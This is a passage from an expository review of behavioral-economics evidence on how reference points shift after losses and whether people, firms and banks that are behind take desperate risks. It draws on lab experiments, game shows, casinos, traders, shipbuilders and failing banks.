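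Arkes and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the value function, which is steepest near the reference point. Two separate losses therefore hurt more than one loss of the same total size. With the 1992 formula, separate losses of $2 and $8 have a combined value of −18.2, while a single loss of $10 has a value of −17.1. People can avoid the extra pain by leaving the first loss open and adding any later loss to it. After a gain they have the opposite incentive, because two separate gains feel better than one gain of the same total size. Arkes and colleagues accept that people can't ignore the current price altogether, which would explain why the reference point still moves after losses.

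Arkes and colleagues then tested 100 students with real money. A share bought for $20 went to $26 or $14, and a coin toss would then move it up or down by $4. Before the toss, each student named the lowest price she would accept for the share. From this, they worked out the reference point that would make selling at that price and waiting for the toss equally attractive. The reference point had moved by $5.75 after the $6 gain and by $5.13 after the $6 loss. The published version, *Reference point adaptation* (2008), also reports that people adapted faster to gains than to losses, whether or not they were paid.

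The experiments found a difference in the same direction but different amounts of adaptation. After a loss, the reference point moved 42% of the way in the questionnaire and 86% of the way when money was at stake. The 86% figure also depends on the exponent assumed for the value function. Arkes and colleagues used 0.2, which bends the curve much more than 0.88, partly because no reference point fit some students' prices at the higher exponent.

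### What slow adaptation does to a loser

With the standard exponent of 0.88, the agent that fell from $100 to $60 will toss the coin for $40 as long as its reference point stays above about $86.60, so it stops taking this bet once it has adapted to a third of its loss. If it adapts by 42%, as in the questionnaire, its reference point falls to about $83 and it refuses the bet.

But the agent is still below its new reference point, and it would accept an even bet of $23, which could bring it back to that point. As the agent adapts, it wants a smaller bet before it wants no bet. With an exponent of 0.2, it would accept the $40 toss even after 86% adaptation, so the result from the paid experiment doesn't show that people stop gambling after a loss.

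A losing streak can keep an agent in the loss domain indefinitely. Suppose an agent's reference point closes 42% of the remaining gap to its current position each month. Three months after a single $40 loss, the agent still feels about $8 down. If it then loses $10 every month, the gap never closes, and the agent eventually feels about $24 down after each new loss. An agent that adapted fully each month would feel only $10 down.

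*Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* builds this process into a mathematical model of an investor. Her best stockholding forms a lopsided V when plotted against her earlier gains and losses, and the speed at which her reference point moves determines how steep the sides are. The model helps explain both the break-even effect and people's willingness to take risks with money they have just won.

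### Old prices that keep their weight

People's reference points may not move a fixed fraction of the way towards the current price. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 63 graphs of share prices to 55 students in Mannheim. The students imagined buying each share and then going on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. They then gave the selling price that would make them neither happy nor unhappy.

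The researchers designed many of the graphs in pairs that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the current, highest, lowest and average prices were the same, but the purchase price was €250 in one graph and €150 in the other. The average reference points were €235 and €182, so a €100 difference in purchase price produced a €53 difference in the average reference point.

Across all the graphs, the purchase price had a weight of about 47%, the average price about 30% and the current price about 24%. The highest price had little effect and the lowest almost none. Arkes and colleagues had suggested that a reference point that rises quickly and falls slowly would end up near the past peak, and cited an experiment by Gneezy in which people's selling decisions fitted that pattern. But the peak did much worse when Baucells and colleagues tested it against the other prices.

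Reference points adapted slightly faster to gains than to losses. When a price began and ended at €200, a temporary rise to €250 raised the average reference point by about €6, while a temporary fall to €150 lowered it by about €4.

For the agent that went from $100 to $60, these weights give a reference point of about $85, just low enough for it to refuse the $40 toss. If the agent stayed at $60 for a long time, the average would approach $60, but the reference point would never fall below about $79, so the agent would always be behind by roughly half of what it lost. The later article *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011) likewise found that the first and last prices mattered most, and that among the prices in between, older ones did not count less than recent ones.

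The holiday in the story lasted only a few days, which gives little basis for applying these weights to a loss that is years old. The students also received a flat fee and made no real trades.

The wording of the question mattered a lot. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked students for the price that would be "neither a gain nor a loss", and they almost always gave the purchase price. The students seem to have treated this as an accounting question. A researcher who used that wording would conclude that reference points hardly move.

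### A theory that can fit either choice

If a theorist can pick the reference point after seeing what the agent did, prospect theory is hard to test, because it can explain both taking a gamble and refusing it. If the agent with $60 tosses the coin, the theorist can say that its reference point is $100, and if the agent refuses, that its reference point has moved to $60.

With the standard value function and true probabilities, the agent is most willing to toss for $40 when its reference point is $100, and requires a 45.7% chance of winning. It is least willing when its reference point is about $57, and requires 69.6%. A theorist who can choose the reference point can therefore explain either accepting or refusing the toss at any chance of winning between those limits. The range is wider if she can also adjust the exponent, the loss-aversion factor and the probability weights.

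Economists have assumed different reference points to explain different facts about the stock market. One explanation for the high average return on shares is that investors keep updating their reference points, so they feel each short-term fall as a new loss and demand a higher return to compensate. But to explain why investors hold on to losing shares, economists usually assume that the reference point stays at the purchase price. Each assumption may be right in its own setting, but a theory can't predict what a losing investor will do next unless it specifies when each applies.

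Baillon and colleagues argue that this lack of clarity about the reference point makes rigorous tests impossible. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory partly addresses this problem by deriving the reference point from what a person could reasonably expect. But they admit that a researcher still has to judge which expectations count as recent. For someone who lost money an hour ago, that judgment can determine whether the theory predicts gambling or caution.

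A fair test would establish the reference point before participants see the bet. A researcher could ask them what amount would leave them neither happy nor unhappy, once before the loss and again just before the bet, to see how far that amount had moved. The researcher would also need to record how much participants expected to have, whether they expected to keep gambling, and any goal or rival they had in mind. She would have to estimate their value curves, loss aversion and probability weights from separate choices.

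A researcher can also infer the reference point from people's choices. Suppose the person with $60 can pick from several fair bets that each risk $40 but offer different prizes. If she counts from $100, the standard curve predicts that she will like the $40 prize best. If she counts from $80, she will prefer a $20 prize, and if she counts from $60, she will refuse them all. The researcher could then use the inferred reference point to predict a new choice, such as whether she will take the $40 toss when her chance of winning is only 47%. She should accept if she counts from $100 and refuse if she counts from $80.

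## Records of gamblers, game-show contestants and professional traders

Suppose a racegoer has bet $10 on each of eight races and lost every time. In the last race, $10 on a horse at odds of 8/1 would win $80 and bring her back to zero. Many other racegoers are also behind by then, because a bet on a random horse loses 23% of the stake on average (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010, *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*). If losing bettors want to break even without raising their stakes, they should move from favourites to outsiders as the day ends.

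### The last race of the day

Prospect theory predicts this shift. Bets at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 lose about 18% on average, so an 8/1 horse wins about 9% of the time. With the 1992 value curve and probability weights, the racegoer who is $80 down takes the $10 bet but would have refused it before the first race. She takes it only because she overweights the small chance of winning. With accurate weights, she would need a chance of nearly 10%.

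McGlothlin reported in 1956 that bettors shifted towards outsiders late in the day. *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (Ali, 1977, reprinted in 2008) reported the same shift in 20,247 harness races. In these early studies, moderate outsiders gave a worse return in the last race than earlier in the day, which means that people were betting too much on them. The shift seemed large enough that some researchers found it profitable to back the favourite to finish in the first three in the last race, even after the track took its share.

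Snowberg and Wolfers looked for the same pattern in all 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Returns in the last race of the day differed slightly from those in other races, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that any effect in the older data had since disappeared.

This doesn't prove that losing racegoers had stopped chasing their losses. Odds reflect all the money bet on each horse, including money from people who are ahead or have just arrived. Bettors who follow the odds closely can also cancel out a shift towards longshots by backing the favourite when it becomes good value. And a racegoer who tries to recover $80 by staking $80 on an even-money favourite is also chasing her loss, but her bet moves the odds in the opposite direction to a bet on a longshot.

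Outsiders are poor bets in races throughout the day, including the last. Bettors who back the favourite in every race lose 5.5% of their stakes, while those who back horses at 100/1 or longer lose about 61%. They might accept the worse returns on outsiders because they enjoy risk, or because they treat tiny chances as larger than they are. Both explanations fit the prices of bets on the winner, so Snowberg and Wolfers tested them against the prices of exactas, which are bets on the first two horses in order.

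Simple bets on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse give about the same return, so bettors seem to misjudge both horses' chances to a similar degree. If misjudgment alone explains the odds, the two possible exactas on these horses should also give similar returns. If bettors love risk, they should accept a lower return on the riskier exacta, the one with the 9/1 horse first. The misjudgment explanation predicted actual exacta prices better. Snowberg and Wolfers add that the "misjudgment" could equally be a preference, in which case it resembles prospect theory's decision weights.

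Racetracks may cause some of the misjudgment. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) examines the morning line, the odds that tracks print on race cards, which have no formal effect on payouts. Horses with morning-line odds of 1/1 should win about half the time but win nearly two in three races, so a racegoer who trusts the card will underrate favourites. None of these explanations depends on bettors being behind, so heavy betting on outsiders is not by itself a sign of gambling for resurrection.

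### Deal or No Deal

The television show *Deal or No Deal* has a better way of putting people behind. In the Dutch version, a contestant chooses one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain known prizes from one cent to €5 million. She then opens some of the others. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy her briefcase, and she either accepts and leaves or refuses and opens more.

Deal or No Deal requires no skill, so luck alone decides whether a contestant falls behind. A scoreboard shows her the prizes that remain, and nobody else bears her losses. The offers she gets for her briefcase follow a predictable pattern, rising from less than 10% of the average remaining prize towards 100%, and they give no information about what it contains.

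In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants in three countries. They counted a contestant as a loser in a round if her average remaining prize would be among the worst third even if she next opened the smallest prize left. They defined winners in the opposite way. The table shows how often each group accepted the banker's offer from the second round on.

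| | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Losers refused more often although the banker usually offered them a higher percentage of the average remaining prize. In the seventh and eighth rounds of the German show, offers to losers averaged 107% and 117%, and the losers turned down all 24.

A Dutch contestant called Frank refused €75,000 in the sixth round and then opened the briefcase containing €500,000, the last large prize. By the final round he had two prizes left, €10 and €10,000, and the banker offered him €6,000. He refused, although the gamble was worth only €5,005 on average, and went home with €10.

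Prospect theory can explain Frank's refusal if he had already given up on the big prizes and was trying to save what was left. If he still measured his losses from the €75,000 he had turned down, even €10,000 would have left him far behind, and the 1992 formula predicts that he would accept anything above about €5,500. If he measured them from €10,000, the formula predicts that he would accept anything above about €5,930, so he should still have narrowly taken the deal. With the average exponent of 0.71 from the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, he would have held out for about €6,700, but only if he measured his losses from €10,000.

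Winners also took more risk than neutral contestants. Post and colleagues explain both results by a reference point that moves too slowly, and illustrate this with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000:

| Contestant | Reference point | Lowest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loser | €75,000 | €52,255 |
| Neutral | €50,000 | €44,169 |
| Winner | €25,000 | €47,745 |

Only the neutral contestant could end up with either a gain or a loss, so loss aversion affects her alone and makes her the most cautious of the three.

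Smaller stakes don't seem to explain why losers took more risks. If people worried less about risk when less was at stake, winners would have been the most cautious group, because they play for larger sums, and they weren't. Post and colleagues also ran the game in a classroom with two groups of 40 students, one playing for an average prize of about €40 and the other for about €400. The larger prizes made almost no difference. Both groups stopped after 6.9 rounds on average, and the highest offers they refused averaged 82.4% and 82.5% of the remaining prizes' value. In the €40 game, losers accepted 3% of offers, neutral students 21% and winners 19%. Bad luck had as strong an effect as on television, but the effect of good luck nearly vanished.

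A model with a slow-moving reference point also predicted the Dutch contestants' choices better than expected utility did, getting 85% right instead of 76%. Some of that improvement may come from the model's extra parameters. But Andersen and colleagues found no loss aversion among contestants on the British version of the show, and Blavatskyy and Pogrebna found no sign that British and Italian contestants overweighted a small chance of a large prize.

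### Within and between casino visits

Casino customers lose their own money, whereas game-show contestants lose money they only hoped to win. In *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020) used individual customers' slot-machine records. They treated a loss as a paper loss until the customer left the casino and as a realized loss after that.

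During a visit, customers took more risk after losing, and the increase was greater after larger losses. On the next visit, a small earlier loss made no difference, but a large one made them take less risk. Imas's theory predicts this pattern, which is clearer here than in the Mannheim replication.

Unlike subjects in an experiment, though, casino customers decide when to stop. Those who want to stop after a loss go home, so records of continued play over-represent people who want to chase their losses. A customer who lost heavily on her last visit may also bet less because she has less money. Either effect could produce part of the pattern without any change in customers' reference points.

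Casino evidence on people who are ahead fits the game-show results less well. In a field experiment with 917 casino customers, Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025) found that those given free play at the entrance took less risk than the others.

### Chicago traders and currency funds

Professional traders have more practice than casino customers, so they should be less prone to chasing losses. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. This is consistent with traders judging each day separately and wanting to avoid ending it with a loss.

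Losing traders also accepted worse prices for the chance to recover, buying contracts at higher prices and selling them at lower prices than had prevailed earlier. Their trades briefly affected afternoon prices, but the rest of the market seemed able to tell them from trades based on real information. This makes it less likely that the losing traders had simply spotted good opportunities.

O'Connell and Teo (2009), in *Institutional Investors, Past Performance, and Dynamic Loss Aversion*, followed the currency trades of 512 large investment funds, which held an average of about $145 million each in foreign currencies. The funds cut their risk after losses, the opposite of gambling for resurrection, and raised it slightly after gains. The response to losses was stronger and lasted longer.

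The reduction was modest in money terms, although O'Connell and Teo call it aggressive. When they analysed gains and losses together, an unusually good week, worth $3.4 million to a typical fund, led it to add about $960,000 to its holdings over the next month, less than 1% of the average fund's position. The response to losses alone was larger than this combined figure implies.

O'Connell and Teo tested several ordinary explanations. If lenders were forcing funds to sell, a loss on the yen should have made a fund cut its holdings of other currencies too, but it didn't. If funds were following rules to sell after a large loss, small losses should have had no effect, but they did have one. O'Connell and Teo prefer the explanation that a person who has just lost money finds a further loss more painful than usual. Barberis, Huang and Santos built this assumption into a model of investors in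 2001.

Their model treats the next trade as a new bet, unlike the model that predicts desperate bets. A win therefore doesn't cancel the earlier loss, and that loss only makes the investor more sensitive to another one.

The difference between the two groups is also hard to explain by limited liability. Fund managers trade with other people's money, so they should be more willing to gamble after a loss than traders who bear their own losses. In these two studies they were less willing. But the groups also differ in training, supervision and how long they hold a position, so the comparison can't rule out limited liability as a cause elsewhere.

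### Why holding a losing share is weak evidence

Many studies of investors report the disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. For example, an investor who bought one share in each of two companies at $50 sells the one that has risen to $60 and keeps the one that has fallen to $40. Prospect theory can explain this as the investor keeping the $40 share for the chance that it will get back to $50.

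But she hasn't taken on any new risk by keeping it. She may expect the price to recover, or she may not want to admit a mistake. She may have sold the other share because its rise had made it too large a part of her savings. A taste for risk would be easier to recognise if she sold something safe to buy more of the losing share, or swapped it for a riskier one. The currency traders who moved their loss limits further away came closer to doing this, because they accepted a larger possible loss than they had planned.

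The effect also varies between groups of investors. Odean found it among private investors in 1998, and Grinblatt and Keloharju found it among Finnish institutions in 2001. O'Connell and Teo found that the currency funds they studied closed 23.3% of their losing positions and 23.0% of their winning ones. With about 1.8 million observations, that difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much. Locke and Mann found that professional futures traders held losing positions longer than winning ones, but found no evidence that this reduced their profits.

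### Pay, skill and selection

These records cover situations that no laboratory could arrange. Slot-machine players risk their own money on bets that lose on average, traders have years of practice, and Frank, a game-show contestant, turned down €75,000. But researchers have less control than in a laboratory over why people fall behind and what they gain by catching up.

Pay can lead the same person to take more risk or less. Earlier research cited by O'Connell and Teo found that growth-fund managers who did badly in the first half of the year tended to take more risk in the second, apparently for the sake of their careers. A good final result attracts new money, and a manager already near the bottom of the rankings has little further to fall. O'Connell and Teo measured reactions over days and weeks, so a manager might cut her risk after a bad week and still gamble after a bad half-year.

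Skill is hard to separate from desperation because a trader's view of the market changes along with her results. A price fall that costs her money in the morning may also convince her that the asset is cheap. Volatile days create a second problem, because more traders lose in the morning and a position of the same size is riskier in the afternoon. Comparing losers with winners on the same day accounts for the volatility but not for changes in a trader's view of the market.

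Employers also influence who appears in the records. *Loss Aversion Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors* uses a survey to measure mutual fund managers' loss aversion. The more loss-averse managers took less downside risk, earned lower risk-adjusted returns and were more likely to lose their jobs. A sample of long-serving managers will therefore contain too few loss-averse ones. Producers of the American version of *Deal or No Deal* chose contestants partly for their looks and personality. Such people may like risk more than most, but that can't explain why the unlucky ones refused more offers, because chance decided who was unlucky.

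## Records of firms: the level they hope for and the level at which they die

A company's aspiration point is the performance its managers hope to reach, and its survival point is the level below which it ceases to exist. Many companies spend years between the two, so their records can show whether managers who are behind take more risks, and whether they still do so as failure gets closer.

### Bowman's paradox

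Economists generally expect riskier businesses to earn more on average, because managers who dislike risk won't accept it unless they expect a higher return. Bowman (1980), in *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, found the opposite within most industries. He collected the return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake) of 1,572 companies in 85 industries from 1968 to 1976. He divided each industry's companies in half twice, once by their average return and once by how much their returns varied from year to year. The more profitable companies tended to have steadier returns in 56 industries and more variable returns in 21, and the other 8 were tied.

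Bowman offered several explanations. Good managers might both raise profits and avoid shocks, and profitable companies can use their accounts to move income from good years to bad ones. He also suggested that low profits push companies into risks that profitable ones don't need to take, which would be a form of gambling for resurrection.

Fiegenbaum and Thomas used prospect theory to develop this last idea in 1988. They assumed that managers compare their company's return with what is normal for the industry, and used the industry median as that target. They predicted that companies below the median would take more risk the further they fell behind, and that above the median higher returns would go with higher risk. They reported finding both patterns.

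### How the pattern can appear by itself

The paradox can appear even if no manager has any taste for risk. Henkel (2009), in *The risk-return paradox for strategic management*, traces much of it to skewness, the tendency of a company's returns to stray further in one direction than in the other. Suppose every company in an industry has the same prospects. In any year it has a 90% chance of earning 12% and a 10% chance of losing 20%. After nine years, luck alone will have divided the companies like this:

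| Bad years out of nine | Share of companies | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 12.0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 39% | 8.4% | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 17% | 4.9% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 4% | 1.3% | 15.1 points |

The less profitable companies have more variable returns, although all of them took the same risk. This happens because the average and the variation are calculated from the same nine annual returns, so one terrible year lowers the average and raises the variation. Bowman had noticed the problem himself and called it close to a mathematical tautology. Henkel separated this spurious effect from the real one and found that the spurious effect accounted, on average, for more than half of the negative relationship.

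Dividing companies at the median causes a different problem, which affects Fiegenbaum and Thomas's evidence even if returns are not skewed. Suppose all companies can expect to earn 10% a year, but half have steady returns, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and half have volatile ones, with a standard deviation of 15. If returns follow a bell curve, about 27% of the volatile companies will average less than 7% over nine years, and as many will average more than 13%. Only about one steady company in 740 will average less than 7%. Volatile companies therefore fill both ends of the ranking, and risk seems to increase with distance from the median, even though no company took risks because of its position. Their risk-taking put them at the extremes, as it did with the traders who staked $10,000 on each coin toss.

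The paradox also doesn't appear in every period. Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1986), in *Dynamic and risk measurement perspectives on Bowman's risk-return paradox*, found it in the 1970s but not in another period they examined. *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy* argues that comparing averages and variances in this way cannot verify any relationship between risk and return. Better evidence has to come from what managers decided after they knew their results.

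### March and Shapira's two points

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of how executives think about risk and concluded that they do not simply weigh an action's average outcome against its variance. They then developed a model in which a manager's willingness to take risks depends on whether she is focused on the level she hopes to reach or the level at which the firm dies.

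A simplified version shows how this works. Let the survival point be 0 and the aspiration point 100, and let the manager choose how widely next year's result may vary around the company's present position. If she is thinking about her aspiration, she wants a 30% chance of reaching 100. If she is thinking about survival, she wants no more than a 5% chance of falling below 0. (The percentages are only for illustration, and the results follow a bell curve.)

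| Present position | Standard deviation chosen with aspiration in mind | Standard deviation chosen with survival in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 19 | 55 |
| 70 | 57 | 43 |
| 50 | 95 | 30 |
| 20 | 153 | 12 |

As the company declines, the manager takes more risk if she focuses on her aspiration and less if she focuses on the survival point. If she focuses on whichever is closer, her risk-taking rises from 19 to about 95 as the company falls from 90 to 50. It then drops to about 30 when her focus shifts to survival, and continues to fall. It may rise again when the company is close to failing. The manager is then in the same position as the debtor who owes money to the mafia, because only a large win can save the company and caution no longer protects it.

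The model can therefore explain both boldness and caution in a losing company, so testing it requires evidence of the manager's focus other than the company's behavior. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, propose that managers focus on whichever is nearer, their aspiration or the survival point, and that a company's resources set the survival point. A company with plenty of cash, factories and staff can endure many bad years, so its survival point is low. If that point were −300 instead of 0, a manager at 20 would still be much closer to her aspiration and would go on taking large risks.

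Experimenters can also direct people's attention. *Aspirations or survival* describes four randomised studies that do this. In the first, people focused on an aspiration level chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it.

### Near bankruptcy and in the shipyards

Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, were the first to test the model on company data. Their low performers were the companies in the bottom 10% on Altman's bankruptcy score, which combines accounting ratios to predict failure. If attention to survival makes managers cautious, these companies should have reduced their risks as their results worsened. According to Audia and Greve, however, falling performance went with more risk in all three groups of low, medium and high performers, though the size of the effect differed between them.

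These companies may have been so close to failure that caution could no longer help them. But Miller and Chen measured risk by the uncertainty of a company's income, and a collapsing company's income can become uncertain without anyone choosing to gamble.

Audia and Greve avoided this difficulty by studying one decision, whether to expand a factory. They followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, for a total of 178 yearly observations. The smallest company had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. Demand for ships fluctuates a lot, shipyard machinery is hard to sell, and these companies promised their workers lifetime employment, so expanding at the wrong time was expensive. Audia and Greve used each company's own recent returns as its aspiration point.

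Small and large companies reacted in opposite ways. Audia and Greve estimated that when return on equity was 10 percentage points further below the aspiration point, the smallest company had about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had, and the largest had about 31% more. The effect switched from negative to positive at around 1,600 employees. For a broader measure of expansion, which also included buildings and staff, the switch came between 4,000 and 6,600 employees, depending on how they measured profit. The evidence for caution in small companies was firmer than the evidence for boldness in large ones. When Audia and Greve used return on assets to explain the broader measure, the large companies' increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

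Another possible explanation is that small companies with poor results couldn't pay for new machinery. Audia and Greve controlled for the cash each company generated and still found the difference. However, large companies can also borrow more easily, which a control for cash flow doesn't account for. Ref, Hu and colleagues argue in *Motivation and Ability* that most research in this field has failed to separate a company's wish to take risks from its ability to do so.

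It is also unclear whether the large shipbuilders were making bad bets, since a modern shipyard might be what an unprofitable company needs. The study shows that they invested more when they were behind, but not that they accepted a lower expected return for the chance to recover.

### Managers who faced a ruinous loss

When a choice is hypothetical, any manager is able to take the risk. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, gave such choices to managers from 53 companies in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. In a typical opening question, a manager chose between a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. A computer then varied the odds until the manager was indifferent between the two options. Some managers imagined the money was their own, while others decided for their company, with losses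 in the thousands or millions.

Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 158 (71%) were risk seeking when they faced a loss. Laughhunn and colleagues summarised each manager's attitude with an exponent that plays the same role as the 0.88 in the 1992 value function. The median was slightly below 0.5, which implies a far more convex curve. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 would take a bet that either erases a loss or doubles it, even with only a 29% chance of winning. The method did not account for probability weighting, so some of this apparent convexity may come from overweighting small chances of winning.

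The researchers then raised the stakes for 75 of the managers, who had to choose between a sure loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $20 million. They were told that a $20 million loss would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. The number who avoided risk rose from 34 to 48, and 59 of the 75 became at least somewhat less willing to gamble.

The paper's published abstract describes 64% of managers as switching to risk aversion, but that figure includes 27 who avoided risk in both situations. Only 21 managers (28%) switched to caution, and 7 switched the other way. Even with bankruptcy at stake, 27 of the 75 preferred the gamble.

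Larger amounts probably don't explain the change, because other groups' attitudes stayed about the same when their stakes also rose tenfold but without a threat of bankruptcy. The result fits the earlier calculation in which a steep drop in value at the point of ruin made an agent more cautious. But managers could keep their companies alive by accepting the $10 million loss, so the experiment can't test whether they become bold again when the only alternative to a gamble is certain bankruptcy.

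### Quiz champions who were already ahead

People can focus on the wrong reference point even when nobody is in danger of ruin. In *The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira (2012) studied the Tournament of Champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which previous winners compete. Before the final question, each player bets any part of her score on answering correctly. The winners of the first-round games reach the semi-finals, and so do the four losers with the highest scores.

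Boyle and Shapira analysed 55 games from 11 tournaments. They found that $8,000 gave a player who didn't win an 80% chance of reaching the semi-finals, and that $9,300 made it almost certain. Although the players knew this, more than half of the leaders bet enough to protect their lead, and HuffPost (2011) reports that 56% of those who did so were eliminated. Followers were much less likely to take excessive risks.

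In one game from 2001, Michelle had $7,800 and Ryan had $7,000. Ryan could double his score to $14,000, so Michelle bet $6,201 to reach $14,001. Ryan bet $1,000 to reach $8,000. Both answered wrongly, and Ryan won with $6,000 to Michelle's $1,599. She would have won if she had bet only the $200 she needed to reach $8,000.

Boyle and Shapira conclude that leaders focus on their aspiration point, while followers shift their focus between aspiration and survival. In prospect theory's terms, a leader whose reference point is first place sees second place as a loss, even if she would still advance to the next round. She can then take a desperate risk even though no one is ahead of her.

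The bets are weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem. Of the leaders who already had $9,300 or more, 43% bet something, but a player with $12,000 can lose a $1,000 bet and still be safe. Champions may also value winning a televised game for its own sake.

### Too frightened to gamble

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, gave a different reason why people in trouble might avoid new risks. They collected evidence that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and leave control to fewer people. A management team under threat may therefore fall back on what it already knows how to do. It may never think of the gamble that a manager in March and Shapira's model sees and turns down to protect the company.

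The small shipbuilders' behavior fits both accounts. The managers in Laughhunn and colleagues' experiment fit March and Shapira's better, because the computer showed them every option and many still became cautious. Rigidity doesn't always make a company safer. If the familiar strategy is failing, continuing it may be the most dangerous choice. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on threat rigidity and called for more clarity about which kinds of threat produce it.

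### Why studies of companies disagree

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies of companies below their aspiration point that showed an effect on risk. In four, worse performance went with more risk, and in two it went with less. Many more studies have appeared since, but they have not settled the question. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) pooled 113 of them to examine why companies' responses vary. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, in *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, combined 259 estimates from 154 studies. Most of those studies started from the prediction that companies respond more to bad results than to good ones, but the responses they recorded varied widely.

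Some of the variation may come from averaging companies that react in opposite ways. Poor returns on equity seemed to have no significant effect on shipbuilders' machinery until Audia and Greve separated the firms by size.

How far a company falls short of its target may also affect how much risk it takes. In the simplified model above, a company at 90 takes little risk because it needs only a small improvement. But *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) draws on gambling research to argue that managers who only just miss their target become frustrated, dwell on how close they came, and take risks out of proportion to the shortfall.

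Researchers also count very different actions as risk-taking. In an earlier study of shipbuilders, Greve found that companies spent more on research and development when they fell below their aspiration point, but were no more likely to launch new products. He had found something similar among radio stations, which changed their formats more often after poor results but did not make the riskiest kind of change more often. Companies that are behind often search harder for solutions, and researchers who count that search as a gamble will overestimate how often companies take desperate risks.

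## Records of banks close to failure

A bank can keep borrowing from the public when it is nearly broke, which few other companies can do. Insured depositors have no reason to withdraw their money or ask for more interest when the bank takes bigger risks. Banks also have little of their own money at stake. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reports that American banks fund more than 90% of their assets with debt, compared with 52% in one sample of non-financial companies.

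Insurance greatly affects how depositors behave. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) compared a failing bank's deposits in its last financial statement with its deposits on the day it failed. Before federal deposit insurance, deposits fell by an average of 13% between those dates, compared with only 2% in recent decades.

### A bad bet that the owners like

Suppose a bank has assets of $98 million and debts of $100 million. Its managers can close it or make a loan with a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $10 million. The loan loses $4 million on average.

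| $ million | Close now | Loan succeeds | Loan fails | Average with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 98 | 108 | 88 | 94 |
| Creditors receive | 98 | 100 | 88 | 91.6 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |

On average, the owners gain $2.4 million and the creditors lose $6.4 million. Uninsured creditors who knew about the loan would want their money back at once. No interest rate could compensate them, because even if they took everything the bank owned, they would get an average of $94 million, less than they could share today. If all the debts are insured deposits, the depositors receive $100 million in every case and the insurer covers the shortfall, which is $2 million if the bank closes now and averages $8.4 million if it gambles.

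The owners also have little reason to rescue the bank. If they put in $5 million, the assets rise to $103 million, but their shares are worth only $3 million because the other $2 million goes to the creditors. The theory therefore predicts that a failing bank will take more risk and avoid raising new capital.

Expected future profits can remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose the bank has assets of $101 million and its owners expect future profits worth $5 million if it survives, an amount economists call the bank's charter value. Playing safe is then worth $6 million to the owners. The loan gives them a 30% chance of $16 million, worth $4.8 million, so they refuse it. Without the charter value, playing safe would be worth $1 million and the loan $3.3 million, so they would make the loan.

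### The savings and loan crisis, and looting

Before the savings and loan crisis, thrifts financed long, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits, so many became insolvent when interest rates rose sharply around 1980. Regulators let many of them stay open. Benston and Kaufman, whom Ben-David and colleagues cite, described insolvent thrifts that paid above-market rates to attract deposits and lent the money at below-market rates. Between 1988 and 1990, 1,351 banks and thrifts failed, nearly four times as many as in the three worst years after the 2008 financial crisis.

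Congress responded in 1991 with a law, usually called FDICIA, that requires regulators to step in as a bank's capital falls. An undercapitalised bank cannot pay dividends and must have a plan to restore its capital. Lawmakers wanted regulators to seize failing banks before their owners had a strong reason to gamble.

But the owner of the bank in the example doesn't need a gamble to profit at the creditors' expense. If he pays himself a dividend of $10 million, he has the money for certain, and the creditors are left with $88 million. This is the looting that Akerlof and Romer blamed for the thrift failures. The owner can also take money out of the bank through a high salary or loans to himself and his friends.

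Looting and gambling are easy to confuse in a bank's records. Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after financial markets seized up in August 2007. In 2019, Ben-David and colleagues described this refinancing as consistent with gambling for resurrection. But an owner who borrows from his own failing bank may be looting it, with no intention of repaying.

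### What distressed banks did

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on the quarterly reports of American commercial banks, covering 15,915 banks between 1985 and 1994 and 8,131 between 2005 and 2014. They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both its equity as a share of its assets and its Z-score. The Z-score adds the bank's average return on assets to its equity ratio and divides the sum by the standard deviation of the return. It measures how many standard deviations the return would have to fall below its average to wipe out the bank's equity.

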